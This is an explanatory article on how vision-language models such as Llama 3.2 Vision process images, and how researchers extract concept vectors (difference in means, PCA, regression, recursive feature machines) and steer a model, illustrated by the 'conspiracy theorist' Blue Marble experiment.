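# Abstract concepts inside vision-language models, and steering them to change how a model explains a picture

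## How a vision-language model answers a question about a picture

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text as input and writes text in reply. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes an experiment in which researchers strengthened a pattern in such a model's internal activity that they identified with the concept "conspiracy theorist". They then asked the model to explain the origins of the "Blue Marble", the photograph of the whole Earth from the Apollo 17 mission. The model answered in the tone and from the point of view of a conspiracy theorist.

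To judge that experiment, we need to know where in the computation such a pattern could be. The easiest way to learn this is to follow one question from input to answer. *Llama 3.2 Vision*, a walk-through by the chip company Graphcore's research group, does this for a photograph of people around a laptop and the question "What colour shirt is the person to the left of the laptop wearing?" The model is the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released in September 2024. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training.) It is an old model by now, but Meta documented it well.

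### From pixels to vectors

Software first fits the photograph into at most four square tiles of 560 by 560 pixels, then cuts each tile into 1,600 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch has 196 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 588 numbers.

The model compares this list with 1,280 patterns that it learned in training. For each pattern, it multiplies each number in the patch by the number in the same place in the pattern, then adds up the results. This calculation is called a dot product. For patches of similar contrast, a larger sum means a closer match. The 1,280 sums form a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model adds a second vector that marks where the patch was in the picture.

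The patch vectors then pass through the image encoder, a network of 40 processing stages. At every stage, each patch's vector takes in information from all the other patches. Graphcore Research plotted which patches take information from which at one point midway through the encoder. The plots roughly trace the outlines of the people, the laptop, the floor and the wall, although nobody had labelled those regions for the plot.

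Meta's engineers trained the encoder to match pictures with their captions. Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, report that encoders trained this way lose fine detail about where things are. To preserve that detail, they passed on the vectors from five intermediate stages along with the final ones. For each patch, the encoder therefore outputs six vectors of 1,280 numbers, joined end to end into one vector of 7,680 numbers.

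### Blocks, activations and the next token

The language model handles the question in a similar way. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, here of 4,096 numbers. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the research behind the Blue Marble case, write the rest of the process in three lines:

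- A₁ = E(X)
- Aₙ = Bₙ(Aₙ₋₁), for n from 2 to L
- f(X) = R(A_L)

X is the sequence of tokens, and E is the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors. Each B is a block, one of the stacked stages of the language model (many papers say "layer"). R is the readout. Each A is a table with one row per token. Each row is an activation, the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one block. When researchers speak of a concept "inside" a model, they usually mean a property of these rows.

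Each block first applies attention, which moves information between tokens. The block computes a vector called a query from a token's activation. It also computes a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. The dot product of the query with a key determines how much of the matching value the block adds to the token's activation. A small network then transforms each token's activation separately and adds the result to that activation. Because blocks add to the activations instead of replacing them, a vector inserted at an early block can still be present many blocks later, unless the blocks in between cancel it.

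After the last block, the readout uses the final token's activation to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end. In Graphcore's run, the answer began with the statement that the person was wearing a blue-green t-shirt.

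### Two ways to bring the picture in

So far the picture and the question have gone through separate networks. Engineers join them in two common ways, and the choice affects what an experimenter can alter.

In the more common design, the picture becomes extra tokens. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The connector is a trained network that converts the encoder's vectors to the length that the language model uses. The converted vectors, called image tokens, go in the same sequence as the vectors for the words. LLaVA, an early open model, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series both work this way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL as entering the language model's context like the embedding of any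 other token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer connector that merges each two-by-two square of neighbouring encoder vectors into one image token. Each image token then has its own row in the table of activations.

Qwen3-VL, a recent model, receives image information at more than one point. Image tokens enter at the input, and a technique called DeepStack adds vectors from intermediate stages of the encoder to those tokens after each of the first three blocks. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry point determines the answer. They took 64 photographs, recoloured one object at a time from red to blue, and fed the recoloured version to one entry point while the other kept the original. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring at the input changed 65 to 74 percent of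 the answers about the object, and recolouring in the added vectors changed none. In the original DeepStack model, the figures were 5 percent for the input and 63 percent for the added vectors. A finding about image tokens in one model may therefore not carry over to another, even if both use DeepStack.

Llama 3.2 Vision keeps the picture out of the text sequence, which contains only a placeholder for it. Meta inserted eight cross-attention layers among the 32 blocks of an existing text model, roughly one after every four blocks. In these layers, the queries come from the text tokens, and the keys and values come from the image encoder. When the model processes the word "laptop", the word's query can match the keys of the patches that show the laptop, and the layer adds the values of those patches to the word's activation.

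Grattafiori and colleagues give several reasons for using cross-attention. In their training data, an image averaged 2,308 tokens and the accompanying text 192, so not passing every patch through every block saves computation. They also wanted to guarantee that adding vision would not change the model's performance on text alone. In the same project, they handled speech differently, feeding it into the language model as tokens among the text tokens.

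The difference matters for steering. Beaglehole and colleagues steer text models by adding a vector to every token's activation at every block. In a Qwen model, this would change the image tokens as well as the text tokens. In Llama 3.2 Vision, it would leave the encoder's vectors unchanged and could affect what the model takes from the picture only by changing the queries.

### Whether Meta changed the language model

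Much of the research on concepts in language models uses only text. Its results are more likely to hold for a vision-language model if the language model inside has the same weights as the one studied. Meta built Llama 3.2 Vision on the text model Llama 3.1, and very probably kept the text model's weights unchanged.

In the main stage of training, Meta trained the cross-attention layers and the image encoder but "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters", according to its release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024). Meta wanted developers to be able to replace Llama 3.1 with the new model without losing any text abilities. The model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, also describes a separately trained adapter on top of Llama 3.1.

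The announcement is vaguer about post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. It lists rounds of fine-tuning and preference training but doesn't specify which weights changed. Grattafiori and colleagues report that, in vision experiments before the release, they replaced the raw text model with its instruction-tuned version before fine-tuning and kept those weights frozen, so that only the encoder and the adapter changed. They describe the preference training that followed as training of the vision adapter. The released models were probably trained the same way, but this is an inference, because the experiments used development models that were "not yet ready for release". *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports frozen language-model weights, but it cites Meta's own paper for this, so it isn't independent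 evidence. Meta has published the weights of both models, so comparing them directly would settle the question.

Even though the weights are frozen, the activations change when the model is given a picture. The cross-attention layers add visual information to the activations of the text tokens, so the old blocks operate on inputs that Llama 3.1 would not have produced by itself. Because the weights are frozen, a pattern found with text plausibly keeps its meaning when a picture is present, but researchers still have to test this. This is less certain for Qwen2.5-VL because, according to *A failure of Imagination*, its developers began with the text model Qwen2.5 and then trained the encoder, the connector and the language model together. But the weights can also stay frozen in the token design, since Khayatan and colleagues note that some developers train little more than the connector.

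### Directions and projections

The "patterns" in this research are mostly directions. If an activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, it would be a point on a sheet of paper. The first number would be its distance to the right and the second its distance upward. The sheet would be the activation space, and a direction would be an arrow on it. By convention, researchers give the arrow a length of one.

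Take the arrow (0.6, 0.8), which points up and to the right, and the activation (2, 1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. This number is the projection of the activation onto the direction: drop a perpendicular from the point to the line of the arrow, and it lands two units along. The activation (4, −3) has a projection of zero, because it lies at a right angle to the arrow. An activation on the far side of that right angle has a negative projection. (Engineers also call the connector in a vision-language model a "projector", which is a different use of the word.)

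Adding three times the arrow to the activation (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises its projection from 2 to 5. Its distance from the line of the arrow stays the same. If the arrow stood only for "conspiracy theorist", this would strengthen that concept and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

A concept vector is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to represent a concept. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a concept from the activations. Steering means adding a concept vector to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs in order to change its output.

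The drawing can show only two arrows at right angles to each other, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. A model could therefore keep many concepts almost separate. But every activation has some projection onto any direction, even one chosen at random, so a projection alone is not evidence that the model uses that direction.

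### Two senses of "explanation"

The word "explain" has two easily confused uses in this field. In the Blue Marble case, the researchers asked the model to say what the picture shows and where it came from. Such an explanation can be true or false, and it can take the point of view of an astronomer or a conspiracy theorist. Steering is supposed to change this kind of explanation, which is the kind that matters here.

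Researchers who study these models more often use "explanation" to mean an account of why a model gave its answer. Khayatan and colleagues use the word this way when they review work on explaining the behaviour of vision-language models. Such an account describes the model's computation and is hard to obtain. Graphcore Research mapped the attention from words to patches in the shirt example and found that the attention falls on the laptop one token before the word "laptop". They warn that this is only a rough indication, because the model has 256 separate cross-attention components and the researchers are far from knowing how it solves the task.

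A model can also explain its answer when a user asks. It generates the explanation through the same next-token process as any other output, and the explanation may or may not correctly describe how the model computed the answer.

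## What an abstract concept is, and how a stance differs from a topic or a tone

The researchers in the Blue Marble case labelled their direction "conspiracy theorist". A direction with that label might make a model write about conspiracy theories, sound suspicious, imitate a certain kind of person, or blame hidden plotters for whatever the user asks about. A single answer can do all four. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) describes what seems to be the Blue Marble answer, in which the model claimed that an image of the Earth came from a NASA conspiracy to hide that the Earth is flat. That answer contains both a topic, the flat Earth, and an interpretation, the accusation against NASA, so nobody can tell from it alone which of the two the direction stands for.

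### Five things a direction might represent

The simplest kind of concept is a visible property, such as red, which anyone can check against the pixels. Du and colleagues changed such a property when they recoloured objects from red to blue. An abstract concept isn't visible in any part of the picture. For example, no patch of the Blue Marble photograph shows a conspiracy.

Researchers use "abstract concept" broadly. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of concepts in language models, includes emotions, moral concepts, mental processes and attitudes. Four kinds matter for the Blue Marble case. A topic is what a text is about, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. A tone is how the text sounds, such as suspicious. A role is a character someone speaks as. A stance is a lasting attitude that shapes how a speaker interprets many subjects. For example, a speaker with the conspiracist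 stance interprets events as the work of hidden plotters.

Small changes to a text help to distinguish a claim, a topic, a tone and a stance. Adding "not" to "the Earth is flat" reverses the claim but keeps the topic. Rewriting a suspicious paragraph about NASA in the style of an encyclopedia removes the tone but keeps the accusation. A role ends when the performer steps out of it. If the conversation moves from space photography to a bank failure, the topic changes, but a speaker with a conspiracist stance will suspect a plot there too.

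*What are They Thinking?* defines an attitude as "a settled way of perceiving someone or something". A stance is an attitude with a wide scope. MIT News uses "stance" more loosely. It gives "fear of marriage" and "fan of Boston" as examples, though each is an attitude toward one thing, and it classes "conspiracy theorist" as a personality.

### Hard cases

An article that debunks the flat Earth is about the flat Earth but doesn't take the believers' stance. It may repeat their claims word for word before refuting them. A direction that represents the topic would therefore show up in both the debunker's article and a believer's.

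Llama 3.1 8B appears to contain a direction like this. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues patterns in language models, lists one under the name "Flat Earth". It comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here 131,072). The feature is active on about one token in 10,000. Of the site's descriptions, which language models wrote, one has the feature responding to tokens "asserting or discussing that the Earth is flat", and another mentions arguments about the shape of the Earth in general. If the descriptions are right, this is a topic feature, so its activity would show that the flat Earth had come up but not whether the text endorsed the idea.

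Conversely, an answer can blame a secret plot in a sober tone. A model could describe the Blue Marble photograph in measured prose and conclude that a small group at NASA faked it. A judge who relied on tone would miss this answer. But one accusation doesn't establish a stance, because a historian of Watergate also blames a secret plot, correctly. The stance is a habit of blaming secret plots across many subjects, including those where the evidence supports another explanation.

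An actor playing a conspiracy theorist can speak lines that carry the character's topic, tone and stance without believing them. We can identify a stance from a text, but whether the speaker or writer believes it is a separate question. The stance is especially weak evidence of belief when a language model wrote the text, because a model can write lines for almost any character.

### Conspiracy mentality and particular theories

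Psychologists make a similar distinction between conspiracy theories and conspiracy mentality. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* quotes Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton's definition of a conspiracy theory as the belief that at least two actors worked together in secret to achieve some result, and that their plot is of public interest but not publicly known. Conspiracy mentality is the general tendency to accept such theories.

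Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, measured the two separately. They had 7,673 volunteers rate 38 statements from 0 (certainly not true) to 10 (certain). Of these, 33 were about particular theories, such as the claim that Princess Diana's death was an assassination. The other five named no particular plot. On the English version, the average ratings for those five were:

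- Politicians usually hide the true motives for their decisions: 8.1
- Many very important things happen that the public never hears about: 8.0
- Secret organizations have a great influence on political decisions: 6.5
- Events that seem unconnected often result from secret activities: 4.7
- Government agencies closely monitor all citizens: 3.9

People who agreed with one of the five statements tended to agree with the others. In several studies, their answers also predicted belief in particular theories, even after allowing for other personality measures.

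Bruder and colleagues review earlier research that gives a stronger reason to think the particular beliefs stem from something general. People who believed that Diana faked her own death were also more likely to believe that someone murdered her. People who suspected a plot to kill Kennedy were more likely to accept a conspiracy theory about Red Bull's success that psychologists had invented for the study. A stance can explain this pattern in a way that interest in one topic can't, because the official account is a lie in both stories about Diana. *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style* describes the conspiracist worldview as an "interpretive lens" of mistrust of authority and a conviction that nothing is quite as it seems.

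Sutton, Douglas and Trella (2024) criticize the concept in *Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories*. They point out that someone could score above the midpoint on the five general statements without accepting a single conspiracy theory. For example, the statement about politicians averages an 8, and agreeing with it takes only ordinary distrust. They also find that some psychologists use "conspiracy mentality" to mean the tendency to believe conspiracy theories, while others use it to mean a cause of that tendency. The two uses are incompatible because a tendency can't explain itself.

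A direction labelled "conspiracy theorist" is ambiguous in the same way. It might only summarize what conspiracist answers have in common, or it might help to produce them. Experimenters have an advantage over psychologists here because they can add the direction to a model and see what changes.

Endorsing a flat Earth is also a poor sign of the stance. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024) cite research from their laboratory in which cognitive skills and thinking styles were associated with belief in extremely implausible conspiracy theories but not plausible ones. They question whether people who accept the wildest theories see secret forces everywhere or would agree with almost any nonsense. A steered model that endorses a flat Earth may likewise have become more likely to make false claims in general.

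There may be more than one conspiracist stance. Franks, Bangerter and colleagues (2017) interviewed believers for *Beyond “Monologicality”?* and found an escalating series of types. Belief in one theory encouraged belief in the next in only some of these types. A single direction might capture one type or a mixture.

### What the experimenters define in practice

The main benchmark in this research doesn't draw these distinctions. Beaglehole and colleagues introduced it in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the later version of their paper. It has 512 concepts in five classes of roughly 100 each. MIT News gives examples from each: fears (marriage, insects, buttons), experts (medievalist, social influencer), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), places that someone loves (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson).

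Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) reused the benchmark on text models and describe how it works in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. The experimenters start with 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it" or "Truth is objective", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. They begin half of the prompts with an instruction, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." These prefixed prompts serve as positive examples of the concept, and the plain prompts serve as negative examples. An algorithm then looks for a direction that separates the model's activations on the two groups.

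MIT News describes the data for "conspiracy theorist" differently, as 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 that are not. Taken literally, this would define a topic, and a debunker's article could count as a positive example. The wording is probably a loose summary. Davarmanesh and colleagues say they took their training data for all 512 concepts from the original benchmark, and their samples are instructions to play someone.

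To score a concept, the experimenters ask the steered model five questions, which are the same for every concept in a class. GPT-4o, the judge model, marks each answer 1 if it shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The experimenters try several steering coefficients, which set how much of the vector they add, and keep the best mark for each question. The concept's score is the average of its five marks. The table lists some answers from a steered Llama 3.1 8B that Davarmanesh and colleagues present as good results, along with the strongest conclusion each answer supports.

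| Class | Concept | Question, in short | Steered answer, in short | What the answer demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | mushrooms | What form would a fear take in your sleep? | A little mushroom with a wavy, fuzzy cap, and a shudder | Topic, some tone |
| Experts | number theorist | What question got you hooked? | One about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Topic |
| Moods | overjoyed | Where would you go right now? | Bora Bora, in capital letters | Tone |
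| Places | Copenhagen | What skill would you master instantly? | Danish, to chat with the locals | Topic, liking for one place |
| Personas | Albert Einstein | How would you describe your work to a child? | As a big puzzle, addressed to "mein young friend" | Role |

None of these answers requires a stance in the wide sense. The Copenhagen answer comes closest, because the question had nothing to do with travel. The benchmark shows that researchers can steer many kinds of concept, but a high score on it doesn't mean a model has started to interpret the world differently.

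Keeping the best mark also makes success easier. If an answer had a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, six independent attempts would give a 47 percent chance of at least one pass, and ten would give 65 percent. Answers at neighbouring coefficients aren't independent, so the real effect should be smaller. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried a wider range of coefficients with one of their methods. The score rose from 73 to 76 percent for fears and from 63 to 67 for personas, but fell from 78 to 73 for places and from 79 to 77 for experts, so extra attempts don't seem to raise scores much. More attempts can't lower a best mark if the earlier answers and verdicts stay the same, so the falls most likely occurred because scores vary by a few points from run to run.

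### Playing a conspiracy theorist and taking the stance of one

A more basic objection to the training data is that a prefixed prompt differs from a plain one by containing an instruction to play someone. Neither group contains text by a person who fears marriage, or even an answer from the model, since the experimenters take the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. An algorithm could separate the groups by detecting any instruction to play a person, the mention of marriage, or the model's preparation to answer as someone who fears it. Strictly speaking, the data define "following an instruction to play X", which the researchers interpret as "holding stance X".

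Davarmanesh and colleagues concede part of this. In their example, an instruction to take the role of someone afraid of snakes should greatly affect the model's answer to a question about its greatest fear, but perhaps not its answer about the colour of the sky. Yet the original method labels both prompts as equally good examples of the fear. They therefore grade each prefixed prompt by how strongly the model attends to the instruction. This improved steering, but it ties the concept even more closely to the instruction.

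The vector stands for more than "play someone", because the mushroom vector and the Copenhagen vector have different effects. The experimenters add the vector while asking an ordinary question, without telling the model to play anyone. The training statements are also general remarks with no connection to space photography, so to answer a question about the Blue Marble as a conspiracy theorist would, the model has to infer how such a person would interpret the picture. For the reader, that interpretation is the stance, whether or not anything in the model amounts to belief.

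This reply refutes the view that the vectors encode only obedience. It doesn't show that a steered model believes in conspiracies, but research in this area doesn't need that claim. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), for example, researchers told language models to adopt various personas and gave them several conspiracy questionnaires, including the one by Bruder and colleagues, but they say they don't aim to measure genuine psychological constructs.

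Better comparisons could help separate a stance from the act of playing a role. If the plain prompts also told the model to play someone, such as a person who trusts official accounts, both groups would contain a role-playing instruction, so it could no longer distinguish them. *Concept definitions*, an online catalogue of 20 concepts, uses a related method in which a person defines each concept and GPT-5 uses the definition to write five contrasting pairs of prompts. Another option is to label texts by their content. In *What are They Thinking?*, the labelling prompt contains a concept's definition and a question about whether a text implies the concept. This removes the role-playing instruction, but for the conspiracist stance the texts would have to include debunkers and believers writing on the same topics in the same calm tone.

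Questionnaires could also test a vector after it is made. Adding a flat-Earth topic vector should have little effect on what a model says about Diana or secret organizations. A vector for gullibility should raise agreement with all kinds of nonsense, including claims that involve no conspiracy. Only a vector for the conspiracist stance should raise agreement with the general statements and with many unrelated conspiracy theories without also raising agreement with other false claims.

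## How a concept vector is extracted from a model

Most methods for making a concept vector start from two sets of activations, one from prompts with the concept and one from prompts without it. The methods differ in how they compute a direction that separates the two sets.

### From prompts to activations

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, record the activation of the prompt's last token at the output of every block. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt, because attention only reaches back to earlier tokens. But chat software adds several formatting tokens to the end of a prompt, and which one is recorded greatly affects how well the vector steers.

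MIT News reports that 200 prompts were used for "conspiracy theorist". With activations of 4,096 numbers, each block yields a table of 200 rows and 4,096 columns. The algorithm runs on each table separately, so the conspiracy theorist vector is a set of vectors, one per block.

The two groups of prompts can differ in content alone, without an instruction to play a role. Beaglehole and colleagues wanted a vector to distinguish the physicist Isaac Newton from the American football player Cam Newton. They took sentences from the Wikipedia article about each man and put the same question, "Is this fact about Isaac Newton?", before every sentence.

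### The linear methods

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and there are two prompts of each kind. The concept prompts give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the neutral prompts give (0, −3) and (2, −1).

The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average neutral activation from the average concept activation and scales the result to length one:

- v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

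The mean of the concept activations is (4, 2), and the mean of the neutral ones is (1, −2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives the concept vector (0.6, 0.8). The concept activations have projections of 2.6 and 5.4 onto this vector, and the neutral ones have projections of −2.4 and 0.4. Any threshold between 0.4 and 2.6 separates the two groups.

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from differences between individual prompts. The experimenters pair each concept activation with a neutral one at random, compute the difference d for each pair, and look for the direction along which these differences are largest overall:

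- v = the unit vector that maximizes Σ (v · dᵢ)²

If we pair the example's activations in the order given, both differences are (3, 4) and the direction is again (0.6, 0.8). The other pairing gives differences of (1, 2) and (5, 6), and a direction of about (0.63, 0.78). Beaglehole and colleagues also flip the sign of each difference at random. PCA software usually subtracts the average first, which would remove the shift the differences share. Random flips prevent this by bringing the average close to zero.

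Regression instead trains a probe to predict a label y, which is 1 for concept prompts and 0 for neutral ones. Linear regression chooses weights w and a constant b to minimize the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

- minimize Σ (yᵢ − w · aᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here aᵢ is the activation for prompt i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Logistic regression predicts a probability p between 0 and 1:

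- pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · aᵢ))
- minimize −Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

In both cases, the concept vector is w scaled to length one. Davarmanesh and colleagues try several penalties in each case. A penalty is needed because, with 4,096 weights and a few hundred prompts, infinitely many choices of w would fit the labels perfectly.

### Separating two groups and moving between them

The four activations also show how a good probe can make a bad steering vector. Linear regression without a penalty gives w = (−1, 1) and b = 3, which predict exactly 1 for both concept activations and 0 for both neutral ones. But w points 82 degrees away from (3, 4).

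The reason is that the activations within each group also differ from each other, by (2, 2), which has nothing to do with the concept. Regression separates the groups best along a direction at a right angle to that irrelevant variation. For steering, we want the change that the concept makes. In the example, each concept activation is a neutral activation plus (3, 4). Moving a neutral activation along (−1, 1) never produces the matching concept activation. It soon reaches points that the probe classifies as the concept but that are unlike any activation the concept prompts produced.

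Adding a penalty to the regression reduces the problem. With λ = 10, the regression gives (0.51, 0.86), only 6 degrees from the difference in means. If the groups are the same size, the angle shrinks further as λ grows.

Telling English from Chinese is easy because the characters differ, so Beaglehole and colleagues see no a priori reason why a direction that separates the two should also make a model translate. But adding such a direction did make text models answer in the other language. The researchers call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question.

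### The recursive feature machine

The vectors in the Blue Marble research come from a recursive feature machine (RFM). *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the RFM to let a simple predictor learn which features of its input matter, as neural networks do. The RFM alternates between training the predictor and measuring which directions in the input the predictor is sensitive to.

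The predictor works by similarity. It compares a new activation with every training activation and predicts a label close to those of the most similar ones. The measure of similarity is the Laplace kernel:

- K(a, z) = exp(−√((a − z)ᵀ M (a − z)) / s)

The expression under the root is a squared distance between the activations a and z, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance. The kernel is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth s sets how fast it falls.

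Kernel ridge regression then gives each training activation a weight α. In the formula, K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training activations, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels:

- α = (K + λI)⁻¹ y
- f(z) = Σ αᵢ K(z, aᵢ)

The function f is the trained predictor. With λ = 0, it reproduces the training labels exactly. A larger λ makes the weights smaller, but f then no longer matches every label exactly. For the four activations above, with s = 5 and λ = 0, the weights are 1.33 and 0.65 for the concept activations and −0.01 and −1.08 for the neutral ones.

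Next, the algorithm computes the gradient of f at each training activation. The gradient, written ∇f, is a vector that points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. Multiplying each gradient by itself as an outer product gives a square matrix, and the average of these matrices becomes the new M:

- M ← (1/n) Σ ∇f(aᵢ) ∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ

This is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. The algorithm puts the new M into the kernel, retrains the predictor and repeats this for a set number of rounds. In the example, after one round, a step along the most important direction counts as about nine times as long as an equal step at a right angle to it. In the second round, two activations can therefore differ a lot in the unimportant direction and still count as similar. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) describes the extreme case,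 in which the learned matrix keeps only a few directions. Those directions contain the relevant features, and anything at a right angle to them is irrelevant to the prediction.

The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final M. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the top one is stretched the most. For the AGOP, the top eigenvector is the direction along which the predictor's squared slope is largest on average. After one round on the four activations, the concept vector is about (0.53, 0.85), 5 degrees from the difference in means.

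The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If (0.53, 0.85) is an eigenvector, so is (−0.53, −0.85). With the wrong sign, a positive steering coefficient would suppress the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore project the training activations onto the vector, compute the correlation between these projections and the labels, and reverse the vector if the correlation is negative.

### How a nonlinear predictor gives a single direction

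A nonlinear predictor can still yield a single straight arrow. On a long ridge that runs exactly east to west, for example, the ground slopes only north or south, whatever the shape of the ridge's cross-section. Height is a nonlinear function of position, but it depends only on how far north or south you are.

Suppose the predictor depends on the activation only through its projection onto v, so that f(a) = g(v · a) for some curve g. The gradient at any point is then g′(v · a) times v, which lies along v. The AGOP is the average of g′² multiplied by vvᵀ, so its top eigenvector is v whatever the shape of g, whereas linear regression assumes that g is a straight line.

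This lets RFM detect some concepts that regression misses. Suppose a concept were present when the projection was very high or very low and absent in between. Examples with and without the concept could then have the same mean, so the difference in means would be zero and the best straight line would be flat. A nonlinear predictor's slopes would point in opposite directions on the two sides. Averaging the slopes would cancel them out, but the outer product squares them, so RFM can still find v. However, v would be hard to steer with, because its correlation with the labels would be about zero, which leaves no basis for choosing a sign.

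A concept can also depend on several directions. The AGOP then has several eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and Beaglehole and colleagues can use them together to detect the concept. But they steer with only the top eigenvector, so they lose any information in the others.

### Whether RFM makes better steering vectors

Beaglehole and colleagues added vectors for Cam Newton to a text model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asked it what Newton is known for. With the RFM vectors, the model described a quarterback who played for the Carolina Panthers. With PCA, it described a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers. With linear regression, it credited him with the laws of motion and with inventing the first baseball. The researchers chose these examples, but they also compared five methods for steering models to translate programs from Python to JavaScript, and RFM had the best ratings. For translation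 between human languages, all five did about equally well.

Larger comparisons are less favourable. The table gives percentage success rates for the same 8-billion-parameter text model. The first two columns of numbers come from Davarmanesh and colleagues, who ran the methods on the 512-concept benchmark. The first uses the original benchmark's token, and the second uses a token they selected by how strongly it attends to the instruction. The last column comes from Hsu and colleagues, who averaged over 11 tasks such as writing C++ code, sounding positive and refusing unsafe requests.

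| Method | 512 concepts, original token | 512 concepts, selected token | 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3 | 78.2 | 73.8 |
| Logistic regression | 44.6 | 69.7 | 74.3 |
| Difference in means | 42.1 | 74.4 | 75.9 |
| PCA | 40.9 | 73.8 | not tested |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 50.8 | not tested |

RFM scores highest on the benchmark, but with the better token it beats a simple subtraction of averages by only four points. On the 11 tasks it ranks last of the three methods, as it did in two of the three other models that Hsu and colleagues tested. A random direction scored about 25 on these tasks, so all three methods had found something useful. When Hsu and colleagues let the steering coefficient vary with the context, RFM vectors did best in three models and tied for first in the fourth. People who helped develop RFM took part in both studies, so bias against the method can't explain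 its modest results.

The labels seem to matter more than the algorithm. The graded labels that Davarmanesh and colleagues gave to prefixed prompts are sums of attention:

- yᵢ = Σ Aₜⱼ, summed over the tokens j of the instruction

Aₜⱼ is the attention from the chosen token t to token j. With these graded labels, RFM rose from 78 to 95 percent and linear regression rose from 51 to 84 percent. Linear regression with graded labels therefore beat RFM without them. Difference in means and PCA, as usually defined, can't use graded labels because both methods need two distinct groups.

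The evidence on detecting concepts is also mixed. Beaglehole and colleagues report that, with the best single block of Llama 3.1 8B, RFM detected hallucinations with 82 percent accuracy on one test, compared with 79 percent for linear regression and 71 percent for logistic regression. On another test, logistic regression was the most accurate at 93 percent, and RFM reached 92 percent. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) found in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* that linear probes were more accurate than RFM concept vectors in every comparison on financial texts.

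All these comparisons used text models, but they suggest that a plain difference in means might well have produced a Blue Marble result similar to the one from RFM.

### What extraction costs

UC San Diego reports that the method needed fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor. It needs little data and computing time because it doesn't retrain the language model. The model processes a few hundred short prompts, and kernel regression then solves a system of equations with one unknown per prompt.

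The one-minute figure probably excludes the search for a good steering coefficient. That search took Hsu and colleagues an average of 65 minutes per task with Llama 3.1 8B on a slower processor.

### Dictionaries learned without labels

All the methods described so far start with a named concept. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its dictionary from unlabelled activations, often millions of them. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers behind the Blue Marble case, compared looking for one concept this way to casting a big net to catch one species of fish, and told MIT News that his team goes in with the right bait.

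The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder converts an activation a into a list of coefficients c, one for each entry in the dictionary. A decoder multiplies each entry by its coefficient and adds up the results to get â, an approximation of the original:

- c = σ(W₁a + b₁)
- â = W₂c + b₂
- minimize the average of ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|

The function σ usually sets negative values to zero. The columns of W₂ are the dictionary entries, or atoms. Each atom is a direction in activation space and can be added to activations like any concept vector. The first term of the loss rewards accurate copies. The second penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A variant called TopK enforces this directly by keeping only the largest k coefficients, for example 64, and setting the rest to zero.

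This loss does not measure whether the atoms match concepts that people care about. A concept that rarely appears in the training data adds little to the average error, so the autoencoder may never learn an atom for it. The conspiracist stance could be missing for this reason.

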